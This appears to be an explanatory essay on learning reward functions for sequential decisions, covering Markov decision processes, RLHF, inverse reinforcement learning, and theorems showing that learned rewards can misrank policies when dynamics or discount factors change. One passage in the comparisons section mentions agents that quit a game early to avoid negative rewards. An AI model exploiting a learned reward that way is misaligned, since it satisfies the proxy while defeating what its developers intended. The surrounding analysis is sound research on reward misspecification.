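# Reward models for sequential decisions when the environment changes or outcomes arrive late

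## Rewards, reward models and decisions made in sequence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A reward function gives a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and training tries to make the sum of those numbers large. In a video game, designers can base the reward function on the score. For driving, housework or conversation, nobody has managed to write down everything that matters and give each part the right weight, so researchers fit the reward function to data: people's choices between two examples of behaviour, recordings of an expert at work, or results. A reward function learned from data is called a reward model.

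The best-known reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, score one reply to one prompt. Much useful work, such as tutoring or maintenance engineering, instead involves a series of decisions. Each decision changes the situation for the next, and the result may take weeks to show. The environment may also respond differently after training than it did before. Whether a learned reward still identifies good behaviour under those conditions is a question about sequential decisions, a subject whose mathematics is much older than language models.

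### States, actions and returns

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition dynamics $P$, a reward function $r$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. That probability depends only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property), so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

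Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a small example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The transition dynamics are the physics of the room, which the thermostat cannot alter. Moving the thermostat to a draughty room changes the dynamics but not the reward function.

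A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual, and the advantage is the difference between them:

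$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

For example, an agent looking after a factory machine that has just broken down can patch the fault, which earns a reward of 2 for the time saved, or diagnose it properly, which earns 0. At the next step the machine either runs, for a reward of 10, or stands idle, for 0. It runs with probability 0.2 after a patch and 0.8 after a diagnosis. With $\gamma = 0.9$, patching is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 3.8$ and diagnosing is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 7.2$, so diagnosing is the better action even though its immediate reward is lower.

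If the agent chooses by tossing a coin, the value of the starting state is 5.5, and the advantages are +1.7 for diagnosing and −1.7 for patching. Under the best policy, which always diagnoses, the value is 7.2 and the advantages are 0 and −3.4. The machine is the same in both cases, and only the policy has changed. Rewards are part of the task, but advantages also depend on the policy and the dynamics. The two are easy to confuse when both are just scores attached to actions.

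### How a policy improves

Policy-gradient methods, the family that Lambert credits with popularising reinforcement learning on language models, adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more probable. The advantage sets the size and sign of the push: better than average, more of it; worse than average, less.

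A trajectory's probability is the product of the starting-state probability, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$, so the transition probabilities drop out when we differentiate, and the agent can estimate the gradient without a model of its environment. But the environment still determines which trajectories are sampled and what follows each action, so the gradient is correct only for the dynamics that produced the data.

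In the machine example, let a single parameter control the probability of diagnosing, $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and start at $\theta = 0$, where the agent diagnoses or patches with equal probability. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for diagnosing and −0.5 for patching, so the expected update is $0.5 \times 1.7 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-1.7) \times (-0.5) = 0.85$. Because the update is positive, the agent diagnoses more often. In practice the agent has only noisy samples of the return. The REINFORCE algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average return, from each sample. This reduces the noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action.

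### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. For a prompt $x$ and two replies, it assumes that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of either reply winning. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring reply wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the loss

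$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over a dataset of chosen replies $y_c$ and rejected replies $y_r$. A pair that the model scores 2 points apart in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. The model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number.

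The same formula works for behaviour that unfolds over time if we replace the score of a reply with the return of a trajectory, as Kaufmann and colleagues set out. Christiano and colleagues used this approach in 2017 to train agents on Atari games from human choices between short segments of play. The approach assumes that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards.

Comparisons also leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, which matters more in sequences than in single replies. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the loss when the two clips are equally long. But it can change the behaviour of an agent that can end an episode early or prolong it, because a positive constant rewards every extra step and a negative one penalises it. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid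 negative rewards. They also point out that the reward model is trained to predict comparisons but is then used to train an agent, so a model that predicts well may still yield a suboptimal policy.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes behaviour that is already good and infers what reward it would maximise. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) illustrates this with a car that has to merge onto a congested freeway. A learner uses recordings of when other drivers brake and accelerate to infer how they weigh safety against speed. A common simplification, adopted in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), is to treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, so that only the weights have to be found. In a well-known application, researchers inferred a pilot's preferences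 over 24 features and then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter.

The trouble is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and characterised the whole set of rewards that fit. Suppose that rewards depend on the state alone and the expert takes action $a_1$ everywhere. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces the theorem, $a_1$ is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

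$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ lists the state values under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires that $a_1$ lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. To choose among the rewards that do, Ng and Russell used heuristics that favor rewards separating the expert's action from the next best by a wide margin, and small rewards that are zero in most states. These heuristics select one reward, but the demonstrations don't show that it is the expert's own.

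The condition includes the transition probabilities, so which rewards fit the expert's behavior depends on the dynamics in which the expert acted. In the machine example, an observer sees an expert always diagnose and knows that a running machine is worth 10. From this the observer learns only that the bonus for patching is at most $0.9 \times (0.8 - 0.2) \times 10 = 5.4$, so it could be 2, 0 or −3.

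### Why a reward was expected to travel better than a policy

Copying the expert's actions directly, known as imitation learning or behavioural cloning, avoids the ambiguity. Researchers argued for inferring a reward anyway largely because environments change. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different noise level in the transitions, probably makes a learned policy unusable. On this argument, there is no straightforward way to revise the policy, but the reward function is unaffected.

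Suppose the factory buys new machines on which patches hold nine times out of ten, while a diagnosis still works eight times out of ten. Patching is now worth $2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 10.1$, and diagnosing is still worth 7.2. A copied policy keeps diagnosing, but an agent that has the reward function and retrains on the new machines switches to patching and gains 2.9. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same argument for robot control, where a learned reward can be used to retrain a policy after the robot's body or surroundings change, even when no expert is available. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) reported that its algorithm recovered rewards robust enough to do this under significant variation in the environment.

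I think the argument is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that the learner has the right reward.

A patching bonus of −3 explains the expert's behaviour on the old machines just as well as the true bonus of 2, but an agent trained on it would keep diagnosing on the new ones (7.2 against 5.1). *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) therefore treats transfer to new dynamics as something that must be proved. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) links transfer to demonstrations from sufficiently different dynamics.

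### Language models and the single scored reply

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought reward models to language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons between replies, fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model to score well:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

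The second term penalises distance from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because the reward model is only a proxy and a policy that moves far enough away will produce outputs that the proxy scores wrongly. To train the reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, people ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts.

This set-up keeps very little of the Markov decision process. According to Lambert, prompts come from a dataset, the reply has no influence on the next prompt, one score covers the whole reply, and the discount factor is 1. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) classes the result as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and collects its reward. Before chatbots, work on machine translation with user feedback had already made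 this simplification because, as *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) explains, a reinforcement learning problem reduces to a bandit when actions have no effect on the next state.

One can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Liu's course notes *Reward Learning* call this a Markov decision process "in a degenerate but useful sense". Each transition adds the chosen token to the text, and no other party acts before the episode ends.

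*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) models dialogue with the whole transcript as the state and each reply as an action. The transitions are random because nobody knows what the user will write next. If a user asks why a spreadsheet gives the wrong total, one reply might offer a confident fix while another asks to see the formula. A rater who compares the two never sees the user apply the fix, come back an hour later with a worse problem, or send the wrong total to a client, and the one-shot objective has no term for these later events.

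A good rater may imagine the consequences of a reply. If raters could foresee these consequences and account for them in their choices, a reply's score would be close to its action-value, $Q$, and maximising the score one reply at a time would be sensible. But the score would then depend on how the raters expected users to react and on what they expected the model to do in later turns, so it would no longer be the kind of reward that was supposed to stay valid when the environment changes.

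### Changed dynamics and late outcomes

Sequences raise two difficulties for reward models, and both arise in the part of the formula for $Q$ after the immediate reward. The sum in that part contains the transition probabilities, which may differ between training and use, and the value of the next state, which may depend on outcomes that nobody has observed yet. Either difficulty leads to the wrong answer in the machine example.

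| Situation | Worth of patching | Worth of diagnosing |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines, outcome at the next step | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| New machines, outcome at the next step | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| Old machines, outcome never reaches training | 2 | 0 |
| Old machines, outcome after 42 days, $\gamma = 0.9$ per day | 2.02 | 0.10 |

When training leaves out the outcome, the policy gradient at the coin toss changes from +0.85 to −0.5. More training then makes the agent patch more often, and every number the developers can see improves. Recording the outcome isn't enough if the discount factor is too low. At 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 shrinks to about 0.12 over six weeks. Lambert suggests that discounting may become relevant again for language models as they do more work that involves tool calls, code execution and web browsing, where the steps are separate decisions with different long-term consequences.

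Setting $\gamma = 1$ keeps the late reward at full size but does not show which decision led to it. That is easy to work out with two steps, but with fifty, a single score at the end credits good and bad steps alike unless a method of credit assignment (working out how much each action contributed) divides it up. Delay also makes a change in the dynamics more likely. By the time six-week outcomes arrive, developers may have retrained the policy that produced them, and users may have changed how they respond to it.

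## What theory says about a learned reward when the environment changes

If we watched the factory expert diagnose broken machines for another year, any patching bonus up to 5.4 would still fit the observations. Economists and statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when even unlimited data would fit more than one value of it. Learned rewards are usually partially identifiable, and how much this matters depends on what the developer wants to do with them.

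### Ambiguity that does no harm

If every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policy, a developer who only wants that policy can use any of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this observation into a general test. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ from rewards to data: for demonstrations, $f(r)$ is the policy of an expert whose reward is $r$. The intended use is another function $g$, such as the best policy in some environment. With unlimited data, a sensible algorithm ends up with some reward $r'$ that fits, meaning $f(r') = f(r)$. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if, for all pairs of rewards,

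$$f(r') = f(r) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r') = g(r).$$

$f$ depends on the environment that produced the data, and $g$ depends on the one in which the new policy will run. When the two environments are the same, demonstrations by an optimal or noisily rational expert contain enough information to find an optimal policy, and so do several kinds of trajectory comparison. A change of environment alters $g$ but not $f$, so a reward that passed the test before the change may fail it afterwards.

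If two rewards give the same action-values $Q$, anything computed from $Q$ is also the same for both, including most models of how an expert behaves, so we cannot use it to tell the rewards apart. This is why the negative results below cover whole families of algorithms at once.

### Potential shaping and S′-redistribution

Skalse and colleagues let the reward for a step depend on the next state, $r(s,a,s')$, and list the ways a reward can change and still fit the same data. Two of these changes matter most here.

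Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, a potential, to every state (zero for states that end an episode) and sets

$$r_2(s,a,s') = r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The shaping term adds a state's potential to the reward when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

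S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of the same action and keeps the average fixed. For every state and action,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r_2(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r_1(s,a,s').$$

If we ignore the discount in the machine example and give the reward of 10 when a diagnosed machine starts running, a diagnosis is worth 8 on average, because it works 80% of the time. A reward of 8 regardless of the outcome gives the same average, and so does a reward of 0 for a running machine and 40 for an idle one. The expert would behave the same way in all three cases, even though rewarding an idle machine is absurd. Transitions with probability zero drop out of the sum, so their rewards can be anything.

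The formula for potential shaping contains the discount factor but no transition probabilities, so shaping is harmless when only the dynamics change but can do damage when the discount factor changes. The reverse is true of S′-redistribution, because its formula contains transition probabilities but no discount factor.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce them.

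| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| Policy of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with more errors when the returns are close | Rewards of transitions that cannot occur |
| The same, for whole trajectories from a starting state only | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of transitions that no trajectory reaches |
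| Comparisons of clips without any errors | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything but the order and sign of single rewards; also transitions that cannot occur |

Mistakes turn out to be informative. The usual model of a fallible expert, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(\beta A^*(s,a))$, where $A^*$ is the advantage under the best policy and $\beta$ measures how careful the expert is. In the original machine example, where patching has an advantage of −3.4, an expert with $\beta = 1$ patches about 3% of the time. An observer who knows $\beta$ can work back from the 3% to the 3.4, whereas an expert who never patches reveals only that patching is worse. (Even that assumes that an optimal expert would sometimes take every action that is equally good, which rules out the all-zero reward.)

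Comparisons with errors are even more informative. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer a clip of a single step to an empty clip with probability $\sigma(r)$, so inverting $\sigma$ gives the reward of that step exactly. A rater who never errs reveals only the order of their preferences. For example, if someone prefers a running machine to the patching bonus, and the bonus to nothing, we still don't know whether they would give up the bonus for a better chance of a running machine. Agents often face that decision when outcomes depend on chance.

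This favourable result for comparisons depends on an unusually rich dataset in which raters compare single steps with no steps. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips must have a minimum or maximum length.

### When the destinations swap

Suppose an agent can take action $a$, which leads to state X worth 1, or action $b$, which leads to state Y worth 0. An expert always chooses $a$. A reward of 1 for taking $a$ and 0 for taking $b$ fits the expert's choices perfectly, and so does a reward of 1 for reaching X by any route.

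Now the destinations swap, so that $a$ leads to Y and $b$ leads to X. An agent trained on the reward for $a$ still chooses $a$ and gets nothing, while an agent trained on the reward for X switches to $b$. Before the swap, comparing scores, values or policies could not have distinguished the two rewards.

Comparisons don't settle this case either. The transitions from $a$ to Y and from $b$ to X could not occur in the original environment, so no rater saw them. If $a$ had occasionally led to Y, raters could have compared a clip of $a$ leading to X with a clip of $a$ leading to Y, and their preference would have shown that the destination was what counted.

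Theorem 4.2 of the paper by Skalse and colleagues generalises the example. Let $P_1$ be the dynamics during learning and $P_2$ the dynamics during use, let $r_1$ be the true reward, and let $L(s,a)$ be any table of numbers whatever. Then there is a reward $r_2$ that differs from $r_1$ only by S′-redistribution under $P_1$, and that satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\, r_2(s,a,s') = L(s,a)$$

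for every state and action at which $P_1$ and $P_2$ differ.

For a given state and action, the proof treats the rewards of the possible next states as unknowns in two linear equations. One requires their average under the old probabilities to equal the true reward, and the other requires their average under the new probabilities to equal $L$. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because both sum to 1, so the equations always have a solution.

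If the dynamics differ everywhere, $L$ can be the true expected reward with its sign reversed. The learned reward then fits the data perfectly but ranks all policies in the new environment in reverse order. Skalse and colleagues write that the learned reward is "essentially unconstrained in the deployment environment". Where the dynamics have not changed, the old equation still holds and the average reward of an action is as accurate as before.

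The theorem requires that the reward can depend on the next state and that the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution. The policies of optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts meet the second condition, as does anything else computed from $Q$. Comparisons with Boltzmann errors do distinguish such rewards, so if the discount factor stays the same, a reward learned from them is at risk only on transitions that were impossible or unreachable during learning.

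### A change of one percentage point

One might hope that small changes do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the standard models of expert behaviour cannot guarantee exactly the right optimal policies once the dynamics differ at all, but they presumed that nearly equal dynamics would give nearly the right ones. (A change in where episodes start, by contrast, does no harm, as long as every state was within reach to begin with.)

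A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there is no such guarantee. They measured the gap between two rewards with a distance called STARC, which removes differences due to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, rescales both rewards to the same size, and then measures how far apart they are. The distance is small exactly when optimising one reward in place of the other loses little reward even in the worst case. Its maximum is 1, the distance between a reward and its opposite. If the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, and the dynamics change in even one state, however slightly, two rewards that both fit the data can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

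The machine example shows why. Suppose the learned reward is $10 + k$ when a diagnosed machine runs and $-4k$ when it stands idle. At a success rate of 80%, the terms in $k$ cancel and a diagnosis is worth 8 for any $k$. At 81%, it is worth $8.1 + 0.05k$. The true value is 8.1, but under the learned reward a diagnosis is worth 58.1 if $k = 1000$ and −41.9 if $k = -1000$. Patching is worth 4 on the same undiscounted scale, so an agent with the negative $k$ would switch to patching because diagnosis had become slightly more reliable. Such a small change in the success rate can cause an error this large because the data do not limit the size of $k$.

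### A different discount factor

Potential shaping causes the same kind of trouble when the discount factor changes. Suppose the expert discounts by $\gamma_1$ and the developer trains with $\gamma_2$. The potentials no longer cancel along a trajectory, and what shaping adds to the return is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma_2^{\,t-1}\,\Phi(s_t).$$

The agent now gains or loses reward each time it visits a state with a high potential. The factor multiplying the potential may be very small, but the potential can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that the rewards that fit the data again span the maximum distance if the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping and if, in at least one state, the choice of action affects what happens next. Without the second condition, the agent would never have to weigh a small early reward against a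 large late one, so the discount factor would be irrelevant.

This matters for late outcomes because developers have a good reason to train with a higher discount factor than the one reflected in the data. Suppose an expert who discounts by 0.99 per day can have 8 points today or 10 points in 42 days. The late reward is worth $10 \times 0.99^{42} \approx 6.56$ to the expert, who therefore takes the 8. One reward function that fits this choice pays the true amounts at the true times. Potential shaping yields another, which pays 6.56 on the first day for choosing to wait and nothing on day 42.

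| Reward used for training | Take the early option | Wait, with $\gamma = 0.99$ | Wait, with $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True amounts at the true times | 8 | 6.56 | 9.59 |
| Shaped reward, paid at once | 8 | 6.56 | 6.56 |

The developer cares about the final result, so they train with a discount factor of 0.999. The agent should now wait under the true reward, but under the shaped reward it takes the 8 points, because the 6.56 already includes the expert's impatience and a higher discount factor can't remove it. The demonstrations alone do not show which of the two rewards an algorithm has found.

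People may not have a single discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward after $t$ steps a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ instead of the usual $\gamma^t$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step after that is $30$. With $k = 1$, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the outset, so the person joins. When the time comes to exercise, doing so is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they skip it, and their two choices give an observer conflicting evidence about how much they value fitness. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. For people who discount in any other way, the paper concludes that IRL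 generally cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Low error, high regret

The environment doesn't have to change for a good fit to mislead, because training changes which actions the agent takes. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied the connection between a reward model's average error on its data and the regret of the policy that maximises it. Regret is the return that the policy gives up compared with the best policy, here as a share of the range between the best and the worst:

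$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)}.$$

A low enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one is worth 0, and the bad one makes up one in every thousand examples. A reward model that scores the good action correctly but gives the bad one 11 has an average error of 0.011. That looks very small on a scale of 10, yet an agent trained on this model always takes the bad action, and its regret is 1, the maximum. For this dataset, an average error below 0.01 would rule out the failure, because overrating the bad action by 10 points in one example out of a thousand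 already produces an average error of 0.01. If the bad action appears only once in a million examples, the error must be below 0.00001. A developer who doesn't know how rare the worst actions are in the data can't tell what error would be low enough.

In a language model's training data, almost every possible reply is rarer than one in a million. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches can occur even when RLHF penalizes distance from the starting model. New dynamics make the problem worse because they can lead the agent to states that were rare in the data even if the policy stays the same.

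### How far the worst cases reach

All of these worst-case results show that a bad reward can fit the data, but not how often a learning algorithm would choose one. Each way of avoiding them drops one of the assumptions they depend on.

The theorems allow any reward that one can write down as a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and next state. One escape is to restrict the class, for instance to rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues point out that S′-redistribution on its own then disappears, since it works by changing how the reward depends on the next state. But this helps less than it appears to. Skalse and Abate note that the restricted class still contains combinations of redistribution and shaping, of the form

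$$r_2(s,a) = r_1(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

which average the potential over the old dynamics. In the swap example, let the true reward be 1 for any action taken in X, after which the episode ends. Give X a potential of 1 and every other state 0. The new reward then pays $\gamma$ for choosing $a$ and nothing in X, so it depends only on states and actions, fits the expert, and sends the agent to Y after the swap. Rewards that depend on the state alone would avoid this failure, and researchers have tried them in simulators. The price of any such restriction is that the true reward has to belong to the class. A driver who minds how the car reaches the destination, and not only that it does, has no state-only reward unless the state also records the route.

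A narrower class can also help with the discount factor. Skalse and Abate observe that the result about discount factors no longer applies if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, because the discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal.

The theorems also assume nothing about which of the fitting rewards an algorithm will choose. Real algorithms are biased toward some rewards, such as simple or sparse ones, and some rewards are presumably more likely than others to be the true one. If the true reward is simple with probability $1-\delta$, the algorithm looks for simple rewards, and the guarantee holds among the simple ones, then the learned reward is adequate with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee covers most cases instead of all of them, and it relies on a prior that needs justification. The prior may also not favor one fitting reward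 over another. In the swap example, the reward for $a$ and the reward for X each have two non-zero entries in the table, so sparseness gives no reason to choose either.

Limits on the size of rewards look more promising to me for small changes in the dynamics. The theorems allow rewards of any size, and the example with 81% needed values in the thousands. If no reward may exceed 10 in absolute value, then under the rewards that fit the machine's old behaviour, a diagnosis has a value between 7.98 and 8.1 at the new success rate, and the agent still diagnoses. However, the bound has to be tight compared with the differences between actions, and it doesn't help with a swap.

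A developer can also drop the assumption about the data. Comparisons that include every possible result of an action rule out S′-redistribution for the transitions that raters see. Demonstrations from several environments can rule out rewards that fit only one of them.

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. A language model with a limited context satisfies this assumption in principle, because it has a finite number of possible texts. But a neural network tends to give similar inputs similar scores rather than storing a separate number for every text, so it would be unlikely to learn many of the rewards in the proofs. Skalse and colleagues leave continuous environments and rewards of a fixed parametric form to future work. For large networks, then, the theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show how often a learned reward would fail.

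The results also overstate how well reward learning works because they assume unlimited data, the right model of the expert, and the right dynamics. With finite data the observed policy is always slightly off, and Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can lead to a reward almost as wrong as the distance measure allows. Their first proof used rewards close to zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice, but the problem remains for rewards of a fixed size because a large shaping term can hide a very small signal. A mistake about the dynamics is just as serious. If a developer infers a reward from the expert's behaviour on the assumption that diagnoses work 80% of the time, when the true figure is 81%, there is no guarantee that the error in the reward stays below half the maximum distance, even if the agent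 only ever works on the original machines.

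## Learning a reward from several environments so that it transfers

Fewer rewards are consistent with the factory expert's choices if we watch the expert on both the old and new machines. Patches hold 20% of the time on the old machines and 90% on the new ones, while a diagnosis works 80% of the time on both. An expert who never makes mistakes diagnoses the old machines and patches the new ones. If a running machine is worth 10, choosing to patch the new machines implies that the patching bonus is at least −0.9. Together with the earlier upper limit of 5.4, this puts the bonus between −0.9 and 5.4, which rules out the misleading bonus of −3.

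An expert who makes occasional mistakes lets us find the exact reward, even if we don't know what a running machine is worth. Call that worth $w$ and the bonus $b$. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of diagnosing (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of patching) equal the difference between the two action-values. The expert patches about 3.2% of the time on the old machines and 94.8% on the new ones, which gives log-odds of 3.4 and −2.9:

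$$0.54\,w - b = 3.4, \qquad -0.09\,w - b = -2.9.$$

Each equation has a line of solutions. Raising $w$ by 1 leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged on the old machines if $b$ rises by 0.54, and on the new machines if $b$ falls by 0.09. Only $w = 10$ and $b = 2$ satisfy both equations.

### What each environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the general case. Their expert maximises the return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Such an expert errs much as a Boltzmann-rational one does, and a larger $\lambda$ means more random choices. For any such policy $\pi$ and any table of numbers $v(s)$, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal and gives the states those values:

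$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The expert's behaviour determines the first term. The other two terms are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$, averaged over the dynamics, and they leave one number per state undetermined. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1.

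The undetermined part of the formula contains the transition probabilities, so observing the expert in a second environment gives a different set of possible rewards. If the expert has the same reward in both environments, that reward must be in both sets. Adding the same constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so the constant can't be recovered. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two environments are sufficiently different, only this constant remains undetermined.

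The idea of varying the environment goes back at least to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes the expert. If the learner can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible.

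What counts as "sufficiently different" was hard to check until Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it to a calculation. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

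Each of the two experts has $n$ free parameters, which correspond to the $2n$ columns. A rank of $2n-1$ means that only one combination of these parameters, the constant, fits both experts.

The two experts can also work in the same environment and differ only in how much they discount future rewards, if the actions differ enough in their effects. In the earlier choice between 8 points today and 10 points in 42 days, a second expert who discounts by 0.999 per day would wait, and that choice rules out the shaped reward that gives 6.56 points immediately.

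Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts is enough to fully determine the reward when the state includes a variable, such as the weather or customer demand, whose course depends only on its own past. If every action earned 5 more points on sunny days, people would behave the same as before in every environment, because they can't change the weather. Getting this part of the reward wrong does no harm while the variable stays outside the agent's control. It would start to matter if, for example, a system that used to fill orders began to set prices and so to influence demand.

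### How different is different enough

These results assume that we know the expert's policy exactly. When we only have a sample, the reward we recover can be far off even if the equations have a single solution. Suppose that patches hold 21% of the time in the second factory, against 20% in the first. The expert's log-odds in the second factory are $0.531w - b = 3.31$, so the expert should patch about 3.5% of the time there. The two equations still have a single solution. But if the expert patches 3.2% of the time in our sample, we estimate the log-odds as 3.41, and the solution becomes $w \approx -1.1$ and $b = -4$. An agent trained on this reward would prefer machines to stand idle. With the 90% machines, the same error of 0.1 in the log-odds would change $w$ by only 0.16.

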